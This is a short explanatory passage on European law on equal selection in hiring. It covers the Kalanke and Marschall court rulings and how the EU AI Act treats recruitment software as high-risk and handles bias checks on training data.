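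European law does not require equal selection rates, and it limits what employers can do to achieve them. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's highest court rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were underrepresented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule that allowed a man to be chosen if he had particular reasons in his favour. Automatically reserving places to reach parity would therefore be hard to defend in Europe as well.

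The EU differs more sharply from the current US government on data. Its AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk and requires developers to examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. European privacy law gives special protection to information about ethnic origin, but the Act lets developers use it, under strict conditions, when they cannot detect or correct such biases without it.
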